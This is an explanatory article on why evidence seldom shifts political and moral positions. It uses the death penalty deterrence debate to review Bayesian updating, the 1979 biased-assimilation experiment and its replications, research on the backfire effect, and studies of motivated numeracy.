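# Why factual evidence often fails to change political and moral positions, and whether stories or statistics persuade more

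## What would it mean for evidence to change a political or moral position?

People often keep a political or moral position after seeing evidence against it. Psychologists and political scientists have suggested that people may judge unwelcome evidence too harshly, side with their group, or have good grounds to distrust the source. Their position may also rest on values that facts can't settle. Researchers also study whether statistics about many cases persuade people more than a story about one. Capital punishment is a useful test case for both questions because it combines a factual dispute (do executions deter murder?) with a moral one (do murderers deserve to die?). The best-known experiment in the field, from 1979, also used this topic.

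Suppose someone who supports the death penalty reads a study that finds no sign that executions deter murder. The finding gives them a reason to support the death penalty less only if their support depends at least partly on deterrence. A reader whose support doesn't change has therefore not necessarily ignored the evidence.

### Beliefs and positions

A belief is what a person takes to be true about the world, such as that executions deter murder. A position is what a person favors or opposes, such as keeping the death penalty. Researchers usually call a position an attitude. *When do data visualizations persuade?* (Markant, Rogha and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines a belief as agreement that a claim is true and an attitude as an overall evaluation of something as good or bad.

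In their experiment, online participants looked at scatterplots of real public data on COVID-19 vaccination and labor unions, six for each topic. They estimated how strongly two quantities were related and rated their own attitudes from extremely against to extremely in favor. The plots changed people's estimates, though less so when the data ran against a strong attitude. Attitudes toward vaccination and unions showed little systematic change. Six scatterplots are limited evidence, so the result doesn't show that attitudes can't change. But if the experimenters had asked only about attitudes, they would have missed what people learned.

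There is a logical reason why factual evidence might not change a political or moral position. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers move from statements about what "is" to statements about what "ought" to be without explaining the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that purely factual premises cannot logically entail a conclusion about what is right or good. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* shortens this to "No-Ought-From-Is". Scholars dispute whether Hume meant this. Some think he was denying only that strict demonstration can reveal moral properties. Others think he was describing how people first come to have moral ideas, which in their reading requires feeling as well as reasoning.

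The logical point applies to the death penalty whichever reading of Hume is right. "Executions do not deter murder" doesn't entail "the state should stop executing people" without a further premise, such as that the state should execute people only if doing so prevents murders. A reader who thinks murderers deserve to die will reject that premise, and can consistently accept every number in the study and still support the death penalty.

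Facts can still change a position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume himself allowed that a passion can rest on a mistaken judgment and that it gives way once we correct the judgment. Someone who favors executions only to save lives likewise holds a position that rests on a factual judgment. How much the study should change a reader's position therefore depends on how far it should shift their belief in deterrence and how much of their position rests on that belief.

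### How far should the belief move?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, answers the first part. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express how probable the reader thinks the claim is before seeing the evidence (the prior). The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

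Suppose the reader starts out 80% sure that executions deter murder, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a study with this result is twice as likely to appear if executions don't deter murder as if they do. The likelihood ratio for deterrence is then one half, and multiplying the original odds by it gives new odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%.

The reader has applied Bayes' rule correctly and still thinks deterrence more likely than not. A second study, equally strong and independent of the first, would lower the probability to 50%, and a third such study would lower it to 33%.

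An opponent of the death penalty who starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would move to 1 to 8, or 11%, after reading the first study. Both readers have moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has only shrunk from 60 points to about 56. So if two people still disagree after reading the same study, that is poor evidence that either of them dismissed it.

### How much of the position hangs on the belief?

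A simple model treats a position as a weighted average of the considerations behind it. The weights and scores below are invented for illustration. Each score shows, from 0 to 100, how strongly the reader accepts the consideration as a reason for the death penalty.

| Consideration | Weight | Score before | Score after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions deter murder | 0.30 | 80 | 67 | 24 | 20 |
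| Murderers deserve to die | 0.60 | 90 | 90 | 54 | 54 |
| Everything else (cost, risk of error) | 0.10 | 60 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| **Support for the death penalty** | | | | **84** | **80** |

A 13-point drop in belief in deterrence lowers support by about 4 points. The reader has accepted the study and revised the belief by exactly the right amount, but an observer who looked only at support would see little change and might blame stubbornness. Even if deterrence were completely refuted and that score fell to zero, support would still be at 60. If a reader's support rested on deterrence alone, one study would lower it by the full 13 points.

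The model is crude. People may not add up considerations in this way, and they may change the weights as they go. It also assumes that changing one opinion changes the others that go with it, which is an empirical question. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested a version of this assumption in survey experiments with members of the public and political elites. Even among people whose political views fitted together in the usual way, changing one attitude did not necessarily change related ones, so views can go together without depending on each other.

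### Where evidence can fail

With belief and position separated, there are at least four points at which a piece of evidence can fail to change a position.

A person may never see the evidence. Some people avoid information that challenges their views, which researchers call selective exposure, but this habit is not universal. Markant and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the people most involved in an issue looked for a more balanced mix of information than others did, yet rated the material that supported their views more favorably and changed their attitudes less.

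The person may also see the evidence but not believe it, because the source looks untrustworthy or another explanation seems to fit. In Bayes' rule, such doubt moves the likelihood ratio toward one. If the reader at 80% thought the study's result was only 1.1 times as likely without deterrence as with it, their belief would fall only to 78%. Whether that response is biased or sensible depends on whether the doubt is justified.

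A person may also believe the evidence but find that it has no bearing on their position, as when they give deterrence almost no weight. Someone who changes position because of a fact may have forgotten the fact a month later. An experimenter who asks for opinions five minutes after the message can't detect this forgetting.

These failures need different remedies. A more credible source may persuade a reader who doubts the study, but it won't change the mind of one who accepts the study and supports executions as retribution.

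### How experiments measure change

Researchers can't directly measure what a message did to one person, because they can't observe that person both with and without having read it. They compare groups instead. In a randomized experiment, they randomly assign people to a treatment group, which reads the message, or a control group, which doesn't. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the message, so the difference between their average answers estimates the message's average effect. That average can hide people whose views moved in opposite directions.

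The message may contain statistical evidence, meaning numbers that summarize many cases, such as a graph of murder rates in states with and without the death penalty. Or it may contain narrative evidence, which researchers also call a story or anecdote. This is an account of one or a few particular cases with people and events, such as a robber who shot a shopkeeper in a panic and later told an interviewer that he had never thought about the death penalty. Both examples are about deterrence, and a fair test requires them to share a subject. If the story had been about an innocent man on death row, it would have belonged in a different row of the table above, and an experimenter who compared it with the graph could not tell whether the form or the subject had made the difference.

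Researchers mainly report effects in percentage points or standard deviations (SD). If 60% of the control group favors the death penalty and 56% of the treatment group does, the message lowered support by 4 percentage points. When people answer on a scale, researchers often divide the difference between groups by the SD, a measure of how widely the answers spread, to compare studies that used different scales. In persuasion research, 0.1 SD is a small shift and 0.4 SD is a large one. If answers on a 100-point scale had an SD of 30, the imaginary reader's 4-point drop would be 0.13 SD.

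Effects of that size are hard to detect. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites earlier figures showing that an experimenter who asks for opinions only after the message needs about 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting 0.13 SD would take more than twice as many people. A study with a few hundred participants could easily miss a shift of the size that the worked example calls for, and the researchers could then wrongly report that the evidence had no effect.

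Asking the same question before and after the message reduces the required sample from 1,000 to between 200 and 600, because each person's first answer accounts for much of the variation in the second. A control group is still necessary, since answers can change between the two askings for reasons unrelated to the message. Many researchers avoided this design because they feared participants would stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies, found much the same effects with both, and urged their colleagues to switch. When Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 American adults, effects were about 20% smaller on average among people who had already answered once. They still recommend the design for most purposes, because the standard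 error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, typically fell by about half. Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that asking only afterwards is still the default in political science. A modest difference between two published effects may therefore come from the design rather than the message.

Pollsters often ask people directly whether a piece of information made them more or less supportive. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, checked this method against randomized experiments, and one of their tests concerned the death penalty. Participants saw a graphic showing that murder rates had followed very similar trends in states with and without the death penalty. Of the 37 Republicans asked how this had affected them, 24% said they now supported the death penalty more and 8% said they supported it less, according to the corrected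 table in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*. On those figures alone, the evidence seems to have backfired.

The experiment does not support that reading. In the appendix to Graham and Coppock (2021), Republicans who saw the graphic were 0.32 points less supportive on a seven-point scale than Republicans who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.10 to 0.44. This estimate is too imprecise to establish a change in either direction. Democrats mostly reported no change or less support, yet those who saw the graphic were 0.85 points more supportive than those who didn't. With only 103 Democrats split between the two groups, the most likely explanation is chance. The treatment group may have contained more supporters to begin with, which asking participants beforehand would have revealed.

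In 12 of Graham and Coppock's 20 comparisons, people reported changing in the opposite direction from the experimental estimate. Graham and Coppock attribute much of this to response substitution, in which people answer the question they would like to answer instead of the one asked. A death penalty supporter who picks "more supportive" may mean "I still support it". When people could state their position first, the share who reported any change fell by 10 percentage points. Barari et al. (2025) describe the same pattern in work on Donald Trump's indictments, where supporters report becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed.

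People also overlook changes in their own views. Jordan and colleagues asked participants in three of their experiments whether their view had shifted since earlier in the survey. Among those whose answers had changed, half reported no change and another 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. Some of these shifts were probably noise in how people answer surveys. Even so, a person's report that evidence didn't change their view is a weak reason to conclude that it didn't.

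## Do people reject evidence that goes against them?

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) reported the experiment that made resistance to evidence famous. At Stanford University, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. Both groups said afterwards that they held their original view more strongly. The experiment relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed.

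Biased assimilation means rating evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already thinks. Attitude polarization means that two opposed groups move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Someone can judge a study harshly and still shift a little toward its conclusion, so evidence of biased assimilation doesn't prove that attitudes polarize.

### The 1979 experiment

Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 undergraduates in class about their view of the death penalty, whether they believed it was a deterrent, and whether they thought the research supported them. They then picked 48 students with strong and consistent answers, 24 on each side. The political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reconstruct the procedure in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and reprint a lightly updated sample of the materials.

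Both deterrence studies were fictional. One compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighboring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. The other compared murder rates before and after 14 states adopted it. Each student read one study that favored deterrence and one that counted against it. The experimenters varied which method was paired with which result and which result came first. According to Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, neither the pairing nor the order made a detectable difference to how students rated the studies.

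In the neighboring-states study that counted against deterrence, murder rates were higher in the death penalty state in eight of the ten pairs. Students then read a criticism that a different ten pairs might have produced the opposite result. They also read a reply from the supposed researchers, who had repeated the comparison with other states and found the same pattern in seven cases out of ten. The same objection was therefore available to students who liked the result and those who disliked it.

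Students read about the two studies one at a time, each in two stages. They first read a card that gave only the result, and rated how much it had changed their support for the death penalty and their belief in deterrence, on scales from −8 to 8. They then read about the method, the criticisms and the replies. Next they rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and reported their change a second time.

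| Average answer, from −8 to 8 | Supporters (24) | Opponents (24) |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study favoring deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study against deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study favoring deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study against deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty, both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence, both studies | +1.4 | −1.8 |

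Supporters rated the study on their side 3.1 points higher for quality than the opposing study, and opponents rated theirs 1.8 points higher. Opponents rated both studies poorly, giving even the one that agreed with them a score slightly below zero.

After the first card, which gave only a study's result, both groups of students said their views had moved toward the evidence. Supporters of the death penalty who had seen the result against deterrence said their support had fallen by 0.7 points, and opponents who had seen the result favoring deterrence said theirs had risen by 0.4. They reported moving the other way only after reading the method and the criticisms, which gave them details to argue with. Supporters then reported a rise of 0.7 in response to the same study, and opponents reported a fall of 0.9.

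### How people find fault with unwelcome evidence

Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept agreeable evidence at face value and examine disagreeable evidence for flaws. The psychologist Ziva Kunda made this part of a wider theory in a 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She argued that people sometimes want an accurate answer and sometimes a particular one. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, build on her work and call these accuracy goals and partisan goals. They think people try to be fair but mostly fail to notice how much their existing opinions influence them.

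In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith describe how people evaluate an argument. Reading it automatically brings related material to mind, including what they already believe. If the argument fits those beliefs, they judge it more or less as it stands. If it conflicts with them, they deliberately search their memory for anything that would undermine its premises or conclusion. Whatever they find goes into the final judgment along with their other thoughts, so the argument seems weaker.

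An experiment can test Edwards and Smith's account against Kunda's. As they read Kunda, people search memory for support for their preferred conclusion whichever argument they have just seen, so they should spend as much time on welcome arguments as on unwelcome ones and have as many thoughts about each. If Edwards and Smith are right, people should spend longer on unwelcome arguments and have more thoughts about them, mostly objections.

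Their first experiment tested this with 54 University of Michigan students, who had given their opinions four to six weeks earlier. The students read one short argument on each side of seven issues. For the death penalty, the argument against was that executions risk killing innocent people, and the argument in favor was that an executed person will never commit another crime. The researchers asked the students how well each conclusion followed from its premise, and reminded them that this was not the same as agreeing with the conclusion.

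On five of the seven issues, including the death penalty, students with clear opinions rated the argument against their side about half as strong as the one for it. On these issues, they also spent significantly longer reading the opposing argument. Later, given three minutes to list their thoughts about a conclusion, students who disagreed with it raised far more objections than those who agreed. The pattern did not hold for the other two issues, executing minors and checking drivers' blood alcohol, where students had found some of the arguments weak anyway.

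These results are good evidence of unequal scrutiny but weaker evidence about why it happens. Edwards and Smith point out that their model includes no motive. People might search for objections because they want to defend their side, they note, or just because the argument clashes with what they remember. The term "motivated reasoning" therefore describes both a pattern and an explanation for it, and reading times can't confirm the explanation. Researchers have proposed several motives, including the wish to stay in good standing with one's group.

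Taber and Lodge thought that earlier experimenters had used arguments too tame to provoke much feeling, so they took theirs from real organizations such as the National Rifle Association (NRA) and the NAACP, a civil rights group. They ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They also tried to limit the influence of participants' feelings by telling them to set those feelings aside, rate the arguments fairly, and expect to explain the controversy to other students.

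The students rated four arguments on each side from 0 to 100. Those with the strongest opinions, and those who did best on a 17-question test of political knowledge, gave clearly higher ratings to their own side. The least knowledgeable third and the third with the weakest opinions favored their own side little or not at all. On average, students spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, but the knowledgeable and the strongly opinionated spent four to seven seconds longer. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge also asked for the students' thoughts on the arguments. Students made many more comments on arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those comments were hostile.

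In another task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled with its source organization. Knowledgeable students picked arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, opened on average six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Knowing more about politics did not make people less biased here, and it probably gave them more objections to raise.

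If the bias comes from a one-sided search for objections, prompting people to search on the other side should reduce it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one of them on new evidence about social issues. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. This fits the Stony Brook results, where a large bias remained despite repeated requests to be fair.

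### Are left and right equally biased?

American liberals and conservatives both tend to judge the same information more favorably when it suits their politics. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments on this bias, with more than 18,000 participants, in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between how well information suited people's politics and how favorably they judged it was 0.245, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

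According to a reply by Ditto, Chen and colleagues (2019), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost raised three objections: the choice of studies favored a finding of equal bias, the experiments measured sensible Bayesian updating instead of bias, and social psychologists are too ready to treat liberals and conservatives as equivalent. Ditto and colleagues answered the first objection by saying that the studies covered a range of issues central to current political conflict and gave both groups comparable chances to show bias. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* also reports that liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to deny scientific findings that conflict with their attitudes.

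The evidence suggests that the left and right are about equally likely to favor their own side when rating identical information. They may still differ in how many false beliefs they hold, because that also depends on what their politicians and news sources tell them. The Bayesian objection is more serious because it applies to the whole literature, not just the comparison of left and right. Benoît and Dubra (2016) go further in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* and argue that even people who judge evidence without bias can polarize.

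### Do the two sides really move apart?

The 1979 experiment had two weaknesses as a test of polarization. Students reported how much their own views had changed, and Graham and Coppock showed that people judge this poorly. Lord and colleagues also had no control group, because every student read the same mixture of evidence, and only its order and the methods attached to it varied.

Coppock lists at least seven published replications, all of which found biased ratings. The five that asked people how the mixed evidence had changed their views each found polarization on at least one issue, but the five that asked people the same question before and after they read the evidence found no polarization.

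In the four studies in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that participants rated essays in a biased way, and that those who did so more strongly also reported more change in their views. The two sides reported moving apart on capital punishment but not on affirmative action. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) counted a shift as real polarization only if someone went from a moderate position to an extreme one. They excluded shifts from neutral to moderate because those people may just have been forming an opinion. They called polarization in this stricter sense "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

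Taber and Lodge are the main exception. They too criticized the self-reports used in 1979, and they measured positions before and after with six questions instead of one. Among the most knowledgeable third of students who rated arguments about affirmative action, positions ended about 27% further apart than they started. Students whose ratings were the most lopsided also became more extreme, while those with balanced ratings didn't. This is the best evidence that biased judgment leads to polarization, but it comes from groups of about 40 students. No students were randomly assigned to read no arguments, so it isn't certain that the arguments caused the change.

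Guess and Coppock (2018) supplied the missing comparison. They recruited supporters and opponents of the death penalty online and gave each person two invented reports, adapted from the 1979 materials. Each report could favor deterrence, suggest that executions increase murder, or be inconclusive, and people were assigned at random to one of six combinations. The 118 people who received one report for deterrence and one against formed an exact replication of the 1979 study.

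| Results for the mixed-evidence group | Supporters (50) | Opponents (68) |
|---|---|---|
| How much more convincing they found the study favoring deterrence | +4.10 | −2.22 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | +2.58 | −3.06 |
| Actual change in support, 7-point scale | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Actual change in belief in deterrence, 7-point scale | −0.22 | +0.62 |

The first two rows repeat the 1979 findings, with even larger self-reported shifts. The third row, from the same people at the end of the same session, shows no movement apart, and their beliefs about deterrence came closer together. Coppock warns against reading much into this convergence, because people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time, even if nothing has changed their minds.

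Comparing all six randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. The next table gives Guess and Coppock's estimates of how much each additional report changed people's answers on seven-point scales, adjusted for their earlier answers. The figures for opponents' positions include the small corrections in the article's *Errata*, which also gives the number of participants as 686.

| Effect on a 7-point scale | Supporters: belief in deterrence | Supporters: position | Opponents: belief in deterrence | Opponents: position |
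|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each report favoring deterrence | +0.12 | +0.01 | +0.31 | +0.07 |
| Each report against deterrence | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Two reports for instead of two against | +0.96 | +0.68 | +1.02 | +0.23 |

None of these estimates shows people moving away from the evidence. In both groups, two reports in favor of deterrence raised belief in it by about one point compared with two reports against. Each side also responded more to the reports that challenged it than to those that agreed with it, the opposite of what we would expect if people simply rejected unwelcome evidence. The scale may partly explain this, since supporters started near the top and opponents near the bottom, so neither had much room to become more extreme.

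Supporters' positions moved 0.68 points, while opponents' moved only 0.23. The position estimates for opponents are too small to distinguish from zero, even though their belief in deterrence had shifted as much as anyone's.

Guess and Coppock's other two experiments covered gun control and the minimum wage. The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 American adults in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some participants saw graphs from an invented study showing less gun violence in states with stricter gun laws, some saw graphs showing more, and the rest saw no graphs. Neither version had a detectable effect on a combined measure of four policy questions. On a simple question about stricter laws, the graphs showing more violence lowered support by 8 percentage points among people who had favored such laws. Guess and Coppock hadn't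 planned this second analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight.

Opinions shifted more on the minimum wage. Online participants watched two videos that both argued for raising it, both argued against raising it, or took opposite sides. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, those who saw two favorable videos wanted a higher minimum, by $0.60 an hour among opponents of an increase and $1.40 among supporters. Two unfavorable videos lowered the preferred minimum by $0.70 among opponents and $1.70 among supporters. The $0.60 estimate is only marginally distinguishable from zero, but the others are clearer.

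Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 main estimates were in the direction of the information. Guess and Coppock also looked for groups that moved against the information, dividing people by party, ideology, how extreme their opinions were and how much they cared about the issue. They found only one such group: people who thought gun control unimportant became slightly more favorable to it after seeing evidence against it. The result was only weakly significant and disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons.

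Some people may still have moved the wrong way, even if the average didn't. If many had, opinions should have been more spread out after people read the evidence. Guess and Coppock found no reliable increase in spread for guns or the death penalty. For the minimum wage, opinions were more spread out after one of the mixed pairs of videos than after neutral ones. Some people may have moved away from the arguments, or everyone may have moved the right way but some much further than others. The experiment doesn't show which happened.

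### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

The idea that a message can push people away from its conclusion predates the 1979 experiment. Guess and Coppock trace it to a 1944 book on American voters by Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who mentioned in passing "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea widely known with their 2010 paper *When Corrections Fail*. They gave people mock news articles containing a misleading claim, and added a correction to some of them. Conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe the claim. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

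Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tried the same design on many more issues. An earlier version of their work, which Guess and Coppock cite, covered 36 corrections and found backfire in only one. *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, the published version, covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 participants. Wood and Porter concluded that none of the corrections could reliably trigger backfire, even though they had picked divisive issues, where it should have been easiest to find.

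The strongest surviving examples of backfire involve vaccines. Coppock reanalyzed a 2014 experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and others that corrected the claim that vaccines cause autism. Among the third of participants with the least favorable view of vaccines, the correction lowered their stated intention to vaccinate by 0.65 scale points (standard error 0.18). Coppock accepts this as a real backfire, although the correction also made these participants somewhat less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism.

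A 2015 experiment on flu vaccine gave a similar but less certain result. Among people who were highly concerned about side effects, a correction weakened the belief that the vaccine gives people flu, but it also made them less likely to say they would get vaccinated. In both experiments, the correction made people's beliefs more accurate but their plans less consistent with the evidence. Perhaps it brought other worries to mind, though neither experiment establishes that.

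Nyhan no longer thinks that backfire explains much. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), he wrote that later researchers and journalists had exaggerated how general the original finding was. Corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but the improvement often fades, or politicians and the media undo it by repeating the false claim. He considers this a better explanation of why misperceptions last.

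### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock argues that new information usually moves opposed groups in the same direction by similar small amounts. He later called this "persuasion in parallel", in a 2022 book of that title. His 2016 work uses 20 survey experiments on subjects such as free trade, immigration, the Patriot Act and mental illness. The average effect was 0.21 SD, roughly a move from 2 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale. In most cases, some of the effect lasted at least ten days. He found no demographic group, and no group with a particular earlier opinion, that moved away from the information.

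The two imaginary readers in the earlier Bayesian example behaved in much the same way. Both became less confident in deterrence, but they stayed almost as far apart as before. Parallel movement can therefore explain why political disagreements persist even though people respond to evidence.

One objection is that people who calmly read studies for an online survey may be more receptive to evidence than people in a political argument. Coppock tested this in an experiment on global warming by randomly putting some participants in a more contentious frame of mind before giving them information. Both groups moved toward the information. But a survey can only imitate hostility up to a point, and Guess and Coppock leave open the possibility that evidence drives people apart where opponents routinely insult each other. They also note a report of boomerang effects among Republicans who read certain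 messages about climate change.

People can give a study a low rating and still move toward its conclusion. In the exact replication, supporters of the death penalty gave the study favoring deterrence an average of 4.00 for how convincing it was, and the study against it −0.10. But in the full experiment, each report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by about a third of a point. A low rating usually means that the reader treats the study as weak evidence, which under Bayes' rule should still shift belief in the same direction, but by less. Belief in deterrence would rise only if the reader took a finding against it as a reason to believe in it, or came up with objections that outweighed the finding. Some people may do that, but neither supporters nor opponents did so on average.

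## Does group identity decide which facts people accept?

People might examine unwelcome evidence more harshly because accepting it would harm them in some way. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the harm is often social, because someone who accepts a fact their group rejects may lose standing with people they depend on. His theory concerns identity-protective cognition, which means accepting or rejecting factual claims to stay in good standing with one's group. Experiments support part of it, since people usually read political data more accurately when the result suits their side. But Kahan also argued that people who are good with numbers show this bias most strongly, and most tests since 2020 have not found that.

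### What a mistaken belief costs

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that it can make sense for a person to believe what their group believes, even when the group is wrong. Someone who is mistaken about climate change suffers almost no harm from the error, because their own vote or shopping can't alter the climate or any policy. If they disagree with their friends about it, they may lose trust, friendships or even work. If everyone follows their group, though, the public can't agree on the facts it needs to make good policy.

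Kahan and colleagues think group identity influences whether people accept only a few facts. Americans don't split along political lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, so people don't risk losing friends by agreeing with doctors. They feel pressure to side with their group only when a claim has become a sign of which side someone is on, as with climate change or gun control.

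The risk of losing friends explains what people say better than what they think, because they can keep their friends by saying what the group expects without believing it.

Kahan and colleagues predicted that political disagreement about science would be greater among people with better reasoning skills, because skilled people are better at finding reasons to believe what their group believes. Many commentators explain the disagreement more simply, saying that people don't understand the evidence. If so, the political divide should be smaller among people who reason well.

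### The skin cream experiment

To test this, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. In one version, the study was about a new cream for skin rashes. Participants saw only the counts. The last column shows the calculation they needed to make, using percentages from *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020).

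| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 of 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 of 128 = 83.6% |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better than people who didn't. About three users got better for every one who got worse, compared with about five among non-users. The cream seems to work at first glance because the 223 users who got better far outnumber both the 75 users who got worse and the 107 non-users who got better. But more than twice as many people used the cream as didn't, so the fair comparison is between proportions.

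Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table showing whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. The quick reading is that the ban increased crime, but the correct reading is that it reduced crime. Another version swapped the column headings, which reversed both readings. The researchers also swapped the headings on the skin cream table, making four versions in total, and each participant saw one.

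Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, people's politics made no meaningful difference, but their skill with numbers did. About 75% of those in the top tenth on a test of numeracy (the ability and inclination to reason with numbers) answered that version correctly, but only 57% of the top tenth did when the problem was about gun control.

The researchers then used a statistical model to compare people who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three correctly. The table shows how much more likely the first group was to read the gun control data correctly.

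| Advantage of high numeracy, in percentage points | Correct answer suited their side | Correct answer went against their side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Skill with numbers clearly helped people only when the correct answer favored their side, so the most numerate partisans were further apart. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favored their side than when it hurt their side. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the real difference could be small.

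Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to when people stop thinking. The quick reading of the table was always wrong. Numerate participants apparently accepted it when they liked it, but when they didn't, they did the harder calculation and found that the data supported their side. Less numerate participants had the same reason to look again but often couldn't do the calculation.

However, the question was what an invented table of numbers showed, not whether gun bans reduce crime. A person could misread the table without changing any belief about guns, or read it correctly and dismiss it.

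### Are numerate people really more biased?

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported the first failure to replicate this result. They were mainly testing whether a competing interpretation of the table would reduce bias, and found no sign that more numerate people were more likely to misread unwelcome data. Brandt (2017) considered this a poor replication because it had only 66 participants, all students, of whom 1% were conservative. Each student read several tables, which made it easier to compare tables, but the sample was still too small to compare liberals with conservatives or high numeracy with low. Kahan and Peters also objected that the study had too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Their reply, summarized on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, included a successful replication of their own.

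Connor and colleagues report that that replication had 1,596 participants, and they count three more successful replications by other researchers. Washburn and Skitka extended the work to health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage, with 1,347 participants. Khanna and Sood ran three studies on gun regulation, and Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians on climate change.

In their own study, Connor and colleagues asked 746 participants, most of them British, to read tables about either skin cream or whether a stricter immigration policy reduced radicalization. Participants again did better when the correct answer suited their outlook, but the gap was no wider among the more numerate. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, so they could have missed a modest difference.

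Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviews several in which people did worse on political tables than on neutral ones. In one by Lind and colleagues, with 1,015 participants, 69.3% read the table correctly when the answer fitted their beliefs and 50.5% when it didn't. Neither that study nor one by Baker and colleagues, which covered five political issues, found more bias among numerate people. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) didn't find this numeracy effect either.

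The best test so far is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). The researchers tested a large random sample of Americans, rather than volunteers, on five contentious issues. Participants were more accurate when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for their prior beliefs. But more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited them. On this evidence, skill with numbers helps people read unwelcome data rather than avoid it.

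Even the basic political bias doesn't appear on every divisive subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) reports a version of the experiment that used tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Among 1,114 Americans, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all four topics.

Some surveys find larger political divides among people with more cognitive ability. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes one that followed 1,267 Americans from February to July 2020. The wider divide doesn't have to come from biased reasoning, because people with more cognitive ability may simply know more about what their party's politicians and news sources are telling them.

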